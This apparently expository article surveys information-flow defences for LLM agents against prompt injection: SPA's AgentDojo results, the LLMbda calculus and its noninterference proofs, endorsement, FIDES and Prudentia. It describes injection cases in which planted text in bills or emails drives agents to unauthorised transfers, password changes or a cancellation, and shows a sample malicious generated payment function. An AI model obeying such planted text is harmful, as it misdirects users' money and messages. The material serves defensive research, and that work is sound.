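Girrens and Wang ran SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. They tested it with the label checks on and off, and also with invented tools like ACE's:

| Planner sees | Label checks | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| installed tools | off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| installed tools | on | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| invented tools | off | 14.1% | 0.0% |
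| invented tools | on | 6.7% | 0.0% |

Fixing the plan in advance stopped all but 4 of 949 attacks. All four succeeded on the same banking task, where text interpreted by the quarantined model caused three unauthorised transfers and a password change. The labels stopped these attacks too, but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. The checker rejected about 53% of plans, typically because untrusted data would have reached a tool that requires trusted data.

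That is a lot to give up for four attacks, but the benchmark probably understates the labels' value because, as with CaMeL, many of its attacks fail against any fixed plan. A fixed plan would not stop an attack in which a bill lists the wrong account.

The invented tools did far worse here than in Li and colleagues' tests. About three quarters of the runs with them failed because SPA could not match an invented tool to an installed one. The low rate of successful attacks in the last two rows is therefore weak evidence of security, since an agent that does nothing is also safe. Girrens and Wang found five banking tasks that AgentDojo marks as complete even when the agent has not acted. This might help explain why switching on the labels lowered the score by only 6 percentage points in banking, compared with 25 to 35 in the other settings.

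To test stored data, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's tasks into conversations of two to five requests. Turning on the labels lowered task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%. When a later request needed a value that an earlier one had stored, its plan retrieved the value in 95.4% of cases without labels and 89.9% with them. Hiding the values from the planner lowered completion only slightly, from 65.9% to 62.5% without labels. Attacks succeeded in at most 0.6% of runs in any version, but Girrens and Wang say these attacks were a weak test of delayed injection.

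The tests did not include an ordinary agent with the same model, so these figures don't measure any loss in performance caused by the small language itself. Girrens and Wang suggest ways to recover some of the tasks that fail because of the labels, such as setting separate trust requirements for each argument of a tool.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

A complete plan can work even when much of the information is missing. It can pay every bill in a folder, however many there are, and specify different actions for large and small bills. When a task requires a choice, the quarantined model can make it. Girrens and Wang found that 77 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks involve choosing from a set, while only 9 have a condition that decides whether a later action happens. A plan with loops and conditions can therefore handle some of the tasks that Costa and colleagues classed as depending on data.

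SPA's grammar can express even the task of following a landlord's notices. The quarantined model could turn the notices into a list of actions from a fixed menu, and a loop could go through the list, using nested conditions to call the matching tool for each action. The label check would reject this plan, because the list is labeled {U} and every call in the loop would run under that label. A larger language would not change this, because the obstacle is distrust of the landlord's text.

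SPA's grammar does rule out repeating a search until it succeeds, because a loop runs over a collection that exists before the loop starts. A plan could loop over the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] to make five attempts, but the second attempt could not use the first one's results unless a tool had saved them. ACE's `while` loops allow such a search.

Some tasks cannot be planned completely in advance in any language. For example, an agent asked to find out why a payment script fails and repair it must read the error message to know which file to open, then read the file to choose an edit, which may produce an unforeseen error. A planner could list the possible next steps only if it already knew roughly what was wrong. Writing the plan in full Python would help only if the plan could ask a model for more code after reading the error, which neither ACE nor SPA allows.

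## 2026: a calculus that covers agents which generate code

LLMbda, the calculus that Garby and colleagues built for agents, lets a program prompt a model for code at any point, even after reading an attacker's text, and run whatever code the model returns. ACE and SPA rule this out. LLMbda has a noninterference theorem that covers every such program.

The theorem in the first version, from February 2026, assumed that a model always gives the same reply to the same conversation, but real models sample their replies. By July, Garby and colleagues had replaced the assumption with probabilities, checked the proofs by machine, and written an interpreter to which the proofs apply directly.

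### Functions and one conversation

LLMbda is the lambda calculus with labels and a current conversation with a model. The conversation is the only thing a program can change. These are the main constructs:

| Expression | Effect |
|---|---|
| `λx. e` | a function |
| `e1 e2` | calls the function `e1` with the argument `e2` |
| `send e` | adds the value of `e` to the conversation as a prompt |
| `recv` | samples the model's next reply, parses it and evaluates the result |
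| `fork e` | evaluates `e`, then restores the conversation from before |
| `clear` | empties the conversation |
| `ℓ : e` | adds the label ℓ to the value of `e` |
| `ℓ ? e` | tests whether the value of `e` may flow to ℓ |
| `assert ℓ e` | stops the program unless the value of `e` may flow to ℓ |

The shorthand `@e` means `send e` followed by `recv`. The parser turns each reply into a pair, either `[true, value]` or `[false, error]`, so a program can react when the model makes a syntax error. Numbers, strings, lists and records work as usual, and `let` and `if` are abbreviations for function calls.

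The value in a reply may be a function. This function can call a library that the programmer supplies, and it can contain `send` and `recv`, so generated code can request more code from the model. The loop around the model is also an LLMbda program, unlike CaMeL's retry loop.

### What label a reply gets

A conversation has one label, $\ell_c$, for all its messages. The judgement

$$pc \vdash C, e \Downarrow C', V$$

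means that under the program-counter label $pc$ and with the conversation $C$, the expression $e$ evaluates to the labelled value $V$ and leaves the conversation $C'$. With probabilities left out for now, this is the rule for calling a function:

$$\frac{pc \vdash C, e_1 \Downarrow C_1,\ \ell_1 : \lambda x.\, e_3 \qquad pc \vdash C_1, e_2 \Downarrow C_2, V_2 \qquad \ell_1 \vdash C_2,\ e_3[x := V_2] \Downarrow C_3, V_3}{pc \vdash C,\ (e_1\, e_2) \Downarrow C_3, V_3}$$

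The expression $e_3[x := V_2]$ is the function's body with the argument in place of $x$. The body runs under the function's label, so everything it computes has at least that label. The argument keeps its own label and doesn't affect the pc. As in Abadi, Lampson and Levy's calculus, an `if` is a function call, so this rule also handles implicit flows.

The rule for `send` is

$$\frac{pc \vdash C, e \Downarrow \ell_c : c,\ V \qquad \text{flatten}(V) = n : v \qquad pc \sqsubseteq \ell_c}{pc \vdash C,\ \text{send } e \Downarrow (\ell_c \sqcup n) : c + \text{text}(v),\ pc : ()}$$

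Here `()` is an empty value, and "flatten" joins all the labels inside a value into one. If a record contains an account number labelled {U} and a balance labelled {S}, sending the record raises the conversation's label to {U, S}.

For `recv`, let $r$ be any reply to which the model gives a positive probability:

$$\frac{pc \sqsubseteq \ell_c \qquad \ell_c \vdash \ell_c : c + r,\ \text{parse}(r) \Downarrow C', V}{pc \vdash \ell_c : c,\ \text{recv} \Downarrow C', V}$$

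The parsed reply runs under the label of the conversation that produced it, because anything in the conversation may have influenced the choice of code. The browser monitors apply the same rule to `eval`, but use the label of the string being evaluated.

An agent repairing the payment script could run this program, in which `state` holds the files and the bank account:

```
let log = read_file "error.txt" state in
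let repair = (@("Write a function that repairs the script. " + log)).[1] in
repair state
```

The error log has the label {U} because it quotes text from a payee. Sending it raises the conversation to {U}, so the function in the reply also has the label {U}. Suppose the planted text makes the model return

```
λstate. send_money "thief's account" 500 "repair" state
```

The account number is a constant with no label of its own, so explicit secrecy would allow this payment. In LLMbda, the body runs under {U}, so the constant gets the label {U}, and an `assert` inside `send_money` stops the program.

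An honest reply has the same label, so the agent can compute a repaired script, but a tool that accepts only trusted scripts will reject it. The theorem therefore covers agents that write code after reading untrusted data, but such code can do little until somebody decides to trust it. LLMbda provides `endorse` for this, but the theorem holds in its full form only for programs that do not use it.

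The same rules cover retries. A syntax error in the model's first plan comes from a conversation labelled {}, so the model can try again and its next plan is just as trusted. An error message that includes text from the bill raises the conversation's label to {U}, and every later plan in that conversation gets the same label. This closes the gap in CaMeL's retry loop, but a plan written after such an error cannot pay anyone.

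### Why a secret branch may not talk to the model

The condition $pc \sqsubseteq \ell_c$ in both rules prevents a leak through the branch not taken. Garby and colleagues illustrate it with a program much like this one, where `secret` has the label {S}:

```
let _ = @"Remember this: x = false." in
let _ = if secret then @"Set x = true." else () in
@"What is x?"
```

Without the condition, the second message would raise the conversation's label to {S} when the secret is true, and the final answer would correctly have the label {S}. When the secret is false, the program would never send that message, so the conversation and the answer "false" would both have the label {}, even though the answer depends on the secret.

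The interpreter stops the program at the second message because {S} is not allowed to flow to {}. This check is the no-sensitive-upgrade rule, applied to the only state an LLMbda program can change. The rule for `clear` has the same condition.

A fork does not get around it. If the branch contains `fork (let _ = clear in @"...")`, the program stops at `clear`, even though the fork would have discarded the change. The rules do permit raising the label before the branch:

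```
fork (let _ = send ({S} : "") in
      if secret then @"..." else ())
```

The conversation inside the fork now has the label {S} whether the secret is true or false, so the program can continue. When the fork ends, the old conversation returns with its old label. The extra `send` serves the same purpose as the marks that Austin and Flanagan inserted by hand or by testing, but a model would have to include it when writing the program.

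### What a label test reveals

Policies have to check labels. The test `{S} ? recipient` returns true if the recipient's label is {} or {S}, meaning that the recipient is trusted. The result also needs a label. If it took the recipient's label, the test would be useless, because any result showing that data is untrusted would itself be untrusted.

The February version gave the answer only the label pc, and its theorem needed extra conditions on how programs used tests. This program shows why:

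```
let x = if secret then 0 else ({U} : 0) in
{S} ? x
```

If the secret is true, `x` has the label {S} and the test returns true. If the secret is false, `x` has the label {U, S} and the test returns false. If the result is labelled with the pc, it is a public copy of the secret. This cannot happen in a lattice with only two labels, which is why an earlier proof by Austin and colleagues worked there.

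In the July version, the answer to `ℓ ? e` has the label $pc \sqcup \ell$, so the program above returns a value labelled {S}. This labelling is safe. Suppose an observer at $n$ may see the answer, so $\ell \sqsubseteq n$. If the observer may also see the tested value, the value's label is the same in both runs, and so is the answer. Otherwise, the value's label is not at or below $n$ in either run, so it cannot be at or below $\ell$ either, and both runs return false.

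The label on the answer still affects how a policy can use that answer. A program checks whether a note is public by running `{U} ? note`, and the answer has the label {U}. If the program branches on that answer and pays inside the branch, the payment runs under {U}, so a bank tool that requires trusted data rejects the payment.

An `assert` avoids this because it doesn't branch. If the check succeeds, it returns an empty value labelled pc; otherwise, the program stops. The check has succeeded in every run that continues, so its result can be observed only through whether the program continued, which termination-insensitive guarantees don't cover.

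### The dual-LLM pattern as a program

Willison's two models need no special machinery in LLMbda. One library function and a short agent are enough:

```
quarantine = λp. (fork (let _ = clear in @p)).[1]

agent = λgoal. λstate.
    let plan = (@("Write a function of the state that does this: " + goal)).[1] in
    plan state
```

The same model can play both parts, because what separates them is the conversation. If the goal is to pay the December bill, the model might return this plan:

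```
λstate.
    let bill   = read_file "bill-december.txt" state in
    let iban   = quarantine ("Which account number does this bill give? " + bill) in
    let amount = quarantine ("What total does this bill give? " + bill) in
    send_money iban amount "December" state
```

During the first call to `quarantine`, the conversation changes as follows:

| Step | Current conversation | Its label |
|---|---|---|
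| before the call | the goal and the plan | {} |
| `fork`, then `clear` | empty | {} |
| `send` | the question and the bill | {U} |
| `recv` | the question, the bill and the reply | {U} |
| end of the fork | the goal and the plan | {} |

The account number leaves the fork with the label {U}, while the bill's text stays in the fork. If the reading model returns a function where the plan expects a number, the function also has the label {U} and runs under that label when called. As in CaMeL, `send_money` still rejects the payment because the recipient is untrusted.

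Garby and colleagues ran a similar pair of agents on an example from the CaMeL paper. A user wants to send Bob a reminder about a meeting, but Bob's email contains a planted postscript asking for a cancellation notice instead. A single-conversation agent using GPT-4o queued the cancellation, while a plan that GPT-5.2 wrote before the agent opened the email queued the reminder.

In the second case, the labels also show that the attacker's planted text could have redirected the reminder but not changed its wording. The subject and text were trusted when `send_email` checked them, but the recipient had the label {U} because the address came from the email.

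### Programs with random results

Because models sample their replies, the July theorem compares probabilities of results. Each run has a weight, which is the product of the probabilities of the replies it received. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a program asks a model twice to flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.3, then returns the number of heads. If each flip has its own fork, the program returns 0 with probability 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.49 and 2 with probability 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.09. Two different runs return 1, each with weight 0.21, so the program returns 1 with probability 0.42.

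These probabilities sum to 1. If the program went into an endless loop after two heads, the remaining probabilities would be 0.49 and 0.42, which sum to 0.91. A list of probabilities that may sum to less than 1 is a *subdistribution*, and the missing part is the probability that the program never returns a result. In LLMbda, the missing part also covers runs that an `assert` or a blocked `send` has stopped.

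For a given program, $[\![pc \vdash C, e]\!]$ denotes the subdistribution over final conversations and values. For an observer at $m$, $[\![pc \vdash C, e]\!]_m$ groups the outcomes that the observer cannot tell apart and adds up the probabilities in each group.

The strictest guarantee would require these grouped subdistributions to be equal whenever two programs differ only in data the observer is not allowed to see. This is too strict in practice because it would also forbid secrets from affecting whether a program finishes.

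The obvious repair is to compare only the runs that finish, by dividing each probability by their total. Garby and colleagues tried this and found that it is the wrong definition. A small program shows the problem. Let `secret` be 0 or 1 with the label {S}, and let `loop` be a function that never returns:

```
let x = (@"Flip a fair coin. Reply with just 1 or 0.").[1] in
let _ = if x == secret then loop () else () in
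x
```

| | Returns 0 | Returns 1 | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `secret` = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| `secret` = 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Among the runs that finish, the program always returns 1 if the secret is 0 and 0 if the secret is 1. Under the proposed definition, this is a complete leak. But the secret affects only whether a loop ends, which Denning-style rules have always allowed and LLMbda's rules also allow, so the proposed guarantee is false for these rules.

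### Compatible results

Garby and colleagues found a workable definition in a theory unrelated to agents. *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (Hunt, Sands and Stucki, 2022) gave the first general recipe for making an information-flow guarantee termination-insensitive. Until then, researchers had written a new definition for each kind of output.

The recipe orders results by how far the computation has progressed. One result lies below another if further progress could turn the first into the second, and a program that hangs without output gives the lowest result. Two results are *compatible* if some result lies at or above both. The weakened guarantee requires compatible results where the original required equal ones.

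For a program that returns one value, two results are compatible if they are equal or if at least one run hangs, which is the usual termination-insensitive guarantee. For a program that prints a sequence, one sequence must be a prefix of the other, the condition from Askarov and colleagues' 2008 work.

The third result is needed when a program computes several things separately. Suppose one loop computes the first half of a pair and another computes the second. One secret makes the first loop hang, and another makes the second hang. Neither result lies below the other, but both could still become the same complete pair.

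Subdistributions have such an order too. One lies below another if it gives every outcome an equal or lower probability, since making more runs finish can only raise the probabilities. So $\mu$ and $\nu$ are compatible, written $\mu \smile \nu$, if some subdistribution $\omega$ satisfies

$$\mu(q) \le \omega(q) \quad\text{and}\quad \nu(q) \le \omega(q) \quad\text{for every outcome } q.$$

The smallest candidate for $\omega$ takes the larger of the two probabilities for each outcome. It is a subdistribution only if its total is at most 1, which makes compatibility easy to check. In these two examples, a program can return A or B, and the user's balance is secret:

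| | Low balance (A, B) | High balance (A, B) | Larger of each | Total | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | (0.5, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.9 | yes |
| Second program | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.5) | 1.1 | no |

In the first program, finishing some of the stopped runs could make both balances give A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.4. In the second, making the balances match would require A with probability at least 0.6 and B with probability at least 0.5, which is impossible because the total would exceed 1. The balance must therefore have influenced which answer the second program returned, not only whether it returned one.

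The main definition is now short. Write $e_0 \sim_m e_1$ if two expressions are the same except for parts whose labels are not at or below $m$, and similarly for conversations. LLMbda satisfies *termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference* if, for every observer $m$ and every $pc$,

$$C_0 \sim_m C_1 \;\text{ and }\; e_0 \sim_m e_1 \quad\text{imply}\quad [\![pc \vdash C_0, e_0]\!]_m \smile [\![pc \vdash C_1, e_1]\!]_m.$$

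The coin program passes. The larger of each probability in its table is 0.5 for both outcomes, and the total is exactly 1.

Two special cases connect this definition to older ones. If the model always gives the same reply to the same conversation, the definition reduces to ordinary termination-insensitive noninterference, as in the February theorem. If both programs always finish, the definition requires their probabilities to be equal.

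### How much can leak

Compatibility also limits how different two results can be. Let

$$\Delta(\mu, \nu) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_q |\mu(q) - \nu(q)|$$

be the distance between two subdistributions, and let $\text{div}(\mu)$ be the missing probability. Garby and colleagues prove that compatible results satisfy

$$\Delta(\mu, \nu) \;\le\; \frac{\text{div}(\mu) + \text{div}(\nu)}{2}.$$

For the first program in the table, the distance is (0.1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.15. The missing probabilities, 0.3 and 0.2, average 0.25, so the bound holds. For the second program, the distance is (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3, but the missing probabilities average 0.2, so the bound fails.

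The bound is equivalent to compatibility. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference, so the total of the larger probabilities is at most 1 exactly when the bound holds.

If an agent fails to finish in 2% of runs regardless of the balance, changing the balance can shift the probability of any visible result by at most 0.02. A reliable agent that runs once therefore leaks little. An agent that often fails to finish can leak much more, and an attacker who watches many runs can combine small differences.

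The leak can also be certain when it happens. Anyone who sees the coin program return 1 knows that the secret is 0. Hunt and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a program either hangs or outputs its secret boolean, and the choice between the two is arbitrary. It looks thoroughly insecure, but their definition accepts it. They defend the verdict with an equivalent program that makes an arbitrary choice between these two lines:

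```
while x do skip; output false
while not x do skip; output true
```

Each line outputs a constant, and the secret `x` affects only whether the line finishes. A check that ignores termination must accept both lines, so a definition meant to describe such checks must also accept their combination.

Letting the observer learn only how far the program got excludes this case for single values and sequences, but Hunt and colleagues prove that this approach can't reproduce their definition for all data types.

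Garby and colleagues derived their definition from this recipe, then discovered that Smith and Alpízar had proposed essentially the same one in 2011, for a language with coin flips and a Denning-style type system. Smith and Alpízar had also anticipated the two special cases and the bound on leaks. Unruh published an equivalent condition for cryptography the same year.

### A proof that skips what the observer cannot see

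Proving two results compatible requires finding a subdistribution above both. Smith and Alpízar found one by deleting every command that handles secrets from the program and taking the result of the remaining program. Alpízar's *Secure Information Flow via Stripping and Fast Simulation* (2011) develops this technique, called stripping, for several languages. Stripping works in some cases where the usual method, matching the two runs step by step, fails.

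In LLMbda nobody can delete the secret commands in advance, because some of the code does not exist yet and labels appear only during the run. Garby and colleagues therefore delete as they go. They define a second set of rules, the *skipping semantics*, for an observer at $m$. It follows the ordinary rules until a label is no longer at or below $m$. It then abandons that part of the computation and returns an empty value with the same label. This is its rule for calling a function whose label is hidden from the observer:

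$$\frac{pc \vdash C, e_1 \Downarrow^{\sharp} C_1,\ \ell_1 : v_1 \qquad pc \vdash C_1, e_2 \Downarrow^{\sharp} C_2, V_2 \qquad \ell_1 \not\sqsubseteq m}{pc \vdash C,\ (e_1\, e_2) \Downarrow^{\sharp} C_2,\ \ell_1 : ()}$$

The function's body doesn't run at all. The full skipping semantics has 76 rules.

Let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ be the ordinary results for two programs that look the same to the observer, and let $\omega_0$ and $\omega_1$ be the results under the skipping semantics. The proof needs three lemmas:

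- *Stripping*: skipping never lowers the probability of an outcome, so $\mu_0 \le \omega_0$ and $\mu_1 \le \omega_1$.
- *High-blindness*: skipping gives the same result for both programs, so $\omega_0 = \omega_1$.
- *Subdistribution*: the probabilities under the skipping semantics sum to at most 1.

Together they give

$$\mu_0 \;\le\; \omega_0 = \omega_1 \;\ge\; \mu_1,$$

which is exactly what compatibility requires.

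The stripping lemma depends on a version of the 1996 confinement lemma. A computation under a hidden pc can return only a hidden value, and it can change the conversation only if the conversation was already hidden. Skipping such a computation therefore changes nothing the observer can see, except that a computation that might have hung or stopped now finishes. This would be false if a secret branch could send a message to a public conversation, because skipping the branch would remove a visible message.

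The coin program illustrates the argument. For a public observer, the condition `x == secret` is hidden, so the skipping semantics never calls `loop`. It returns 0 and 1 with probability 0.5 each, whatever the secret is, and this distribution lies above both rows of the earlier table.

The same argument covers generated code. If the observer may see a conversation, it is identical in both runs, so the model gives each reply with the same probability and the parser produces the same code from it. If the observer may not see the conversation, the code in the reply would run under a hidden label, so the skipping semantics does not run it. The proof assumes nothing about what the code does, so the theorem holds for every model, including one that an attacker controls, and for every parser.

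### An interpreter inside a proof assistant

Garby and colleagues replaced their Python prototype of about 4,000 lines with an interpreter written in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Their theorems therefore describe the same program that runs their examples. This matters because proving a theorem about rules on paper would not have exposed the mistakes in CaMeL's Python interpreter.

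Lean treats the interpreter as a pure function, which cannot make random choices or call a server. The interpreter therefore takes an extra argument, an *oracle*, which contains a reply for every combination of conversation and position in the run. When a program reaches its third `recv`, the interpreter looks up the reply for the third call and the current conversation. Without the position, two forks that send the same prompt would always get the same reply. The interpreter also takes a limit on the number of steps, so it always returns, even if the program loops forever.

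With a fixed oracle, a run is deterministic. To recover the probabilities, imagine filling in the book at random, drawing each entry independently with the probability that the model gives to that reply. The oracle theorem states that the interpreter then reaches each final state with exactly the probability that the rules assign to it:

$$[\![pc \vdash C, e]\!](C', V) = \Pr\big(\text{the interpreter ends in } C' \text{ with value } V\big).$$

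When running the program with two coin flips, the interpreter reads only two entries. The probability that they are heads and then tails is 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.21, which is the weight the rules give to that run.

In live use, the interpreter calls a real model whenever it needs an entry. The proof does not cover the code for the network request. It treats the live model as one more oracle and assumes nothing about it.

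### What remains assumed

The oracle theorem assumes that the conversation alone determines the probability of each reply, and that separate calls are independent. A hosted model with a memory across conversations would violate these assumptions. If it processed the bill in a fork, the bill's contents could affect its later replies in the main conversation, which would still have the label {}. Clearing a conversation in LLMbda would not prevent this, because it clears only the copy that LLMbda keeps.

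The company that hosts the model also receives every prompt. `send` raises the conversation's label but does not check whether the company may see the data, so a programmer who wants to hide the balance from that company has to put an `assert` before the `send`.

As with any such proof, the library's author still has to label each source correctly and put a check at each sink.

Garby and colleagues list as a limitation that their treatment of tools makes all data sources part of the program. The bank account and the files are fields in a record, and `send_money` returns a new record with one more transaction. In their tests on AgentDojo, a layer of Python code that the proof does not cover copies the record back into the simulated bank after the run.

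A real bank tool would move money during the run. If a plan makes one payment and an `assert` stops the second, the theorem treats the whole run as returning nothing, even though the first payee has the money. An observer who sees payments one at a time can learn about secret data from where they stop, as in the program that counted up to its secret. The recipe for sequences of outputs suggests how to state a suitable guarantee, but someone would have to add outside actions to the calculus and prove that the guarantee holds there.

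The theorem also covers only one run of the program. A failed `assert` ends the run, because LLMbda has no way to catch the error. An outer script that detects the failure and restarts the agent is outside the calculus, and each restart can reveal a little more information, as in CaMeL's retry loop.

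## Deliberately trusting tainted data: from 2001 to generated endorsements in 2026

When a user asks an agent to pay the bill described in `bill-december.txt`, strict tracking blocks the payment, whether the bill is genuine or forged, because the account number has the label {U}. The agent can pay only if someone marks the number as trusted, which is called *endorsement*. The matching operation for secrets is *declassification*, which marks secret data as public.

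Both operations break noninterference on purpose. Once a plan endorses the account number, a change to the bill changes a trusted value. Since 2001, researchers have been looking for weaker guarantees that still hold when programs use these operations.

### Robust declassification

Zdancewic and Myers began with secrets. A program may have good reasons to release some secret data, but an attacker should not get to choose which. They called this condition *robust declassification*. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, explain it this way: if one attack cannot reveal a secret, no other attack can reveal it either. Write $P(s, a)$ for what the attacker sees when the program runs with the secret $s$ and the attacker's input $a$. In its simplest form, the condition is that for all secrets and attacks,

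$$P(s_1, a_1) = P(s_2, a_1) \quad\text{implies}\quad P(s_1, a_2) = P(s_2, a_2).$$

Even a one-line program can violate it:

```
p := u * s
```

Here `p` is public, `u` is untrusted and `s` is secret. An attacker who sets `u` to 1 sees the secret, but one who sets it to 0 sees 0 whatever the secret is.

Type systems enforce the condition by refusing to declassify anything that untrusted data may have influenced, whether directly or through a branch. Suppose a user allows an agent to quote one past payment to the company that sent a bill:

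```
number = ask_model("Which payment does this bill ask about?", bill)
send_message(company, declassify(payments[number]))
```

An honest sender would use the bill to ask about a payment to that company, but a dishonest one could ask about a payment to the user's doctor. The selected payment has the label {U, S} because its selection depends on the bill and the account history is secret. The checker therefore rejects the plan.

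### What, who, where and when

By 2009 there were many such conditions. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification: Dimensions and Principles*, sorted them by four questions: what a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. Robust declassification is about who. The same questions apply to endorsement, and each suggests a different rule for the bill's account number:

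| Question | A possible rule | A plan that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| What? | trust only the account number | endorses the whole text of the bill |
| Who? | only the user decides what to trust | endorses the number because the bill asks it to |
| Where? | endorse only the recipient of `send_money` | also endorses a new password found in the bill |
| When? | endorse only after the user has seen the amount | endorses first and asks afterwards |

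A plan can satisfy one of the four rules and break the others, so a claim that an agent endorses data safely means little unless it is clear which rules the claim covers.

### Data that its author could not read

A programmer can get around robust declassification by endorsing the data first. Cecchetti and colleagues show the danger with a password checker, given here with the labels used so far:

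```
check(guess):                            -- guess: {U, S}
    g = endorse(guess)                   -- g: {S}
    return declassify(g == password)     -- result: {}
```

After the endorsement, `g` counts as trusted, so a checker for robust declassification accepts the last line. But a faulty or malicious part of the program can call `check(password)`. The password has the label {S}, which may flow to {U, S}, so the call is legal and returns true. An attacker can then log in without knowing the password.

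It is a mistake to treat the guess as something the attacker made up, because it may contain a secret the attacker has never seen. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore add *transparent endorsement*, which lets a program endorse data only if the data's author could have read it. The repaired checker makes `guess` less secret by giving it the label {U}. This makes the program safer, because {S} may not flow to {U}, so the program can no longer pass the password as a guess.

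*Nonmalleable information flow* combines robust declassification and transparent endorsement. Cecchetti and colleagues state it for many parties who distrust one another. With only the marks U and S, the typing rules let a program remove either mark from a value only if the value does not have the other and the program-counter label is {}. Data labelled {U, S} therefore never loses either mark, and Cecchetti and colleagues prove that such data always satisfies noninterference.

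This gives a sensible result for the bill-paying plan. The plan may endorse the account number, which has the label {U}. It may not endorse or release the note, which is "large" or "normal" depending on both the bill and the balance. Otherwise a company could choose the size of its bill and learn about the balance from the note.

The 2017 definition relies on recording every declassification and endorsement as an event while the program runs. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) replaces these events with a comparison between two attackers. Only the first can set untrusted data to a function of secrets that the attacker can't read. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, Bob might be able to submit Alice's bid plus one even though he can't read her bid. A program satisfies nonmalleable information flow if the first attacker has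 no more power than the second. Kanniwadi and Myers checked their proofs in the proof assistant Rocq, including the proof for a type system that enforces the property. Their language has loops and assignments but no code generation.

### Endorsement in LLMbda

LLMbda, the calculus for agents that generate code, labels values during the run, so its rule for endorsement works on labels as they arise. Garby and colleagues split each label into a pair ⟨i, s⟩, where i is the part about trust and s is the part about secrecy. With a target label written directly into the program, and with probabilities left out, the rule is

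$$\frac{pc \vdash C, e \Downarrow C',\ \langle i, s \rangle : v}{pc \vdash C,\ \text{endorse}\ \langle i', s' \rangle\ e \;\Downarrow\; C',\ pc \sqcup \langle i', s \rangle : v}$$

Endorsement leaves the value unchanged. The new label combines the target's trust part with the value's secrecy part, so `endorse {}` turns {U} into {} and {U, S} into {S}. The label is also joined with pc, so endorsements in code running under {U} have no effect because the join adds U back.

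A plan can now pay the bill:

```
let iban = endorse {} (quarantine ("Which account number does this bill give? " + bill)) in
```

Unlike transparent endorsement, the rule lets a program endorse data that is both untrusted and secret. The attack on the password checker would still need a declassification to succeed, because `endorse` cannot remove S.

Garby and colleagues prove that their main theorem, noninterference up to termination, still holds for any observer who is allowed to see all untrusted data, a property they call *insulated* noninterference. Removing U reveals nothing new to such an observer, because U hid nothing from them. The payee is one such observer, so the balance can affect what the payee sees only through whether the run finishes, however an attacker words the bill and whatever the plan endorses. The guarantee no longer holds for trusted data, so the text of the bill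 can now affect who gets the money.

How much the theorem promises depends on how the designer splits the labels. Any lattice of labels splits in two trivial ways, and the theorem holds for both:

| Trust part | Secrecy part | What `endorse` can remove | Observers the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| a single label | the whole lattice | nothing | all |
| {} and {U} | {} and {S} | U | {U} and {U, S} |
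| the whole lattice | a single label | U and S | {U, S} only |

In the first row, `endorse` is useless and the theorem is full noninterference. In the last row, `endorse` can remove any mark, and the theorem covers only an observer who sees everything, so it guarantees nothing. Swapping the two parts in the middle row would turn `endorse` into declassification and protect trust instead of secrecy. An agent's developer must therefore publish the split along with the theorem.

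### Counting the bits an attacker controls

Some endorsements are fairly safe because the attacker can influence only a choice among a few fixed values. Suppose an agent files each bill under one of eight tags, such as "energy" or "rent". The bill's author may be able to trick the model that reads it into choosing the wrong tag, but cannot write free text into the trusted part of the system. Each bill can pass at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits through its tag.

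Costa and colleagues built this idea into FIDES, where a label can also record an answer's type, so that a policy can treat a yes-or-no answer less strictly than a sentence. Garby and colleagues point out that the evaluation of FIDES left this exception switched off. They show how to write it as a library function in LLMbda:

```
bounded_endorse = λv.
    let tags = ["energy", "water", "rent", "phone", "food", "travel", "tax", "other"] in
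    let w = endorse {} v in
    if any (λx. x == w) tags then w else v
```

The function has to endorse `v` before testing the value. A test on `v` itself would have the label {U}, so the branch would run under {U} and an endorsement inside it would do nothing. Testing the endorsed copy is harmless because the function returns that copy only if it is on the list. It returns any other answer unchanged and still untrusted. That is a ninth possible outcome, so strictly the limit for this version is about 3.2 bits. Garby and colleagues have not proved a limit for the function.

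A run that makes $k$ choices, each among $n$ values, can pass at most $k \log_2 n$ bits. Ten tags therefore pass at most 30 bits, enough to select one of about a billion combinations. A plan could ask for a twenty-digit account number one digit at a time and endorse each digit. Each choice would pass only 3.3 bits, but the twenty together would pass the whole number, so a useful limit has to cover the whole task. The number of bits also doesn't measure the damage, since one bit is enough to answer "Has the user already approved this bill?"

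### Asking the user once

The user can look at an account number and decide whether to trust it, even though account numbers do not come from a short fixed list. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (ICLR 2026) introduces Prudentia, a version of FIDES that asks the user to endorse data as an alternative to approving each action.

Prudentia tells the planning model which labels its data has and which policies its tools enforce. Before the model can read a hidden variable, it must call a `plan` tool, where it explains why it needs the contents and lists the tool calls it intends to make next. It can then ask the user to endorse the contents. If the user agrees, they enter the conversation as trusted data. If an email contains ten tasks that each need a protected tool, endorsing the email takes one question, whereas approving the tool calls would take ten. If no protected call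 will follow, the model can skip the question and let the conversation become untrusted.

Prudentia does not offer declassification. Its designers thought it better to ask about each call that would release private data than to make the data public permanently, because whether the agent may release it depends heavily on the situation.

On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when nobody could approve anything, and it reduced total approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. On WASP, a second benchmark where every task has a fixed solution, it needed no approvals.

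These figures come from runs without attacks and assume that the user approves every request, so they do not show how often a user would notice a planted item. Endorsing the email means trusting all of it, including an eleventh task that a stranger added at the bottom, whereas someone approving a payment sees the actual recipient and amount. One question about a long email may well be harder to answer correctly than ten questions about short, specific actions.

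### When the planning model decides

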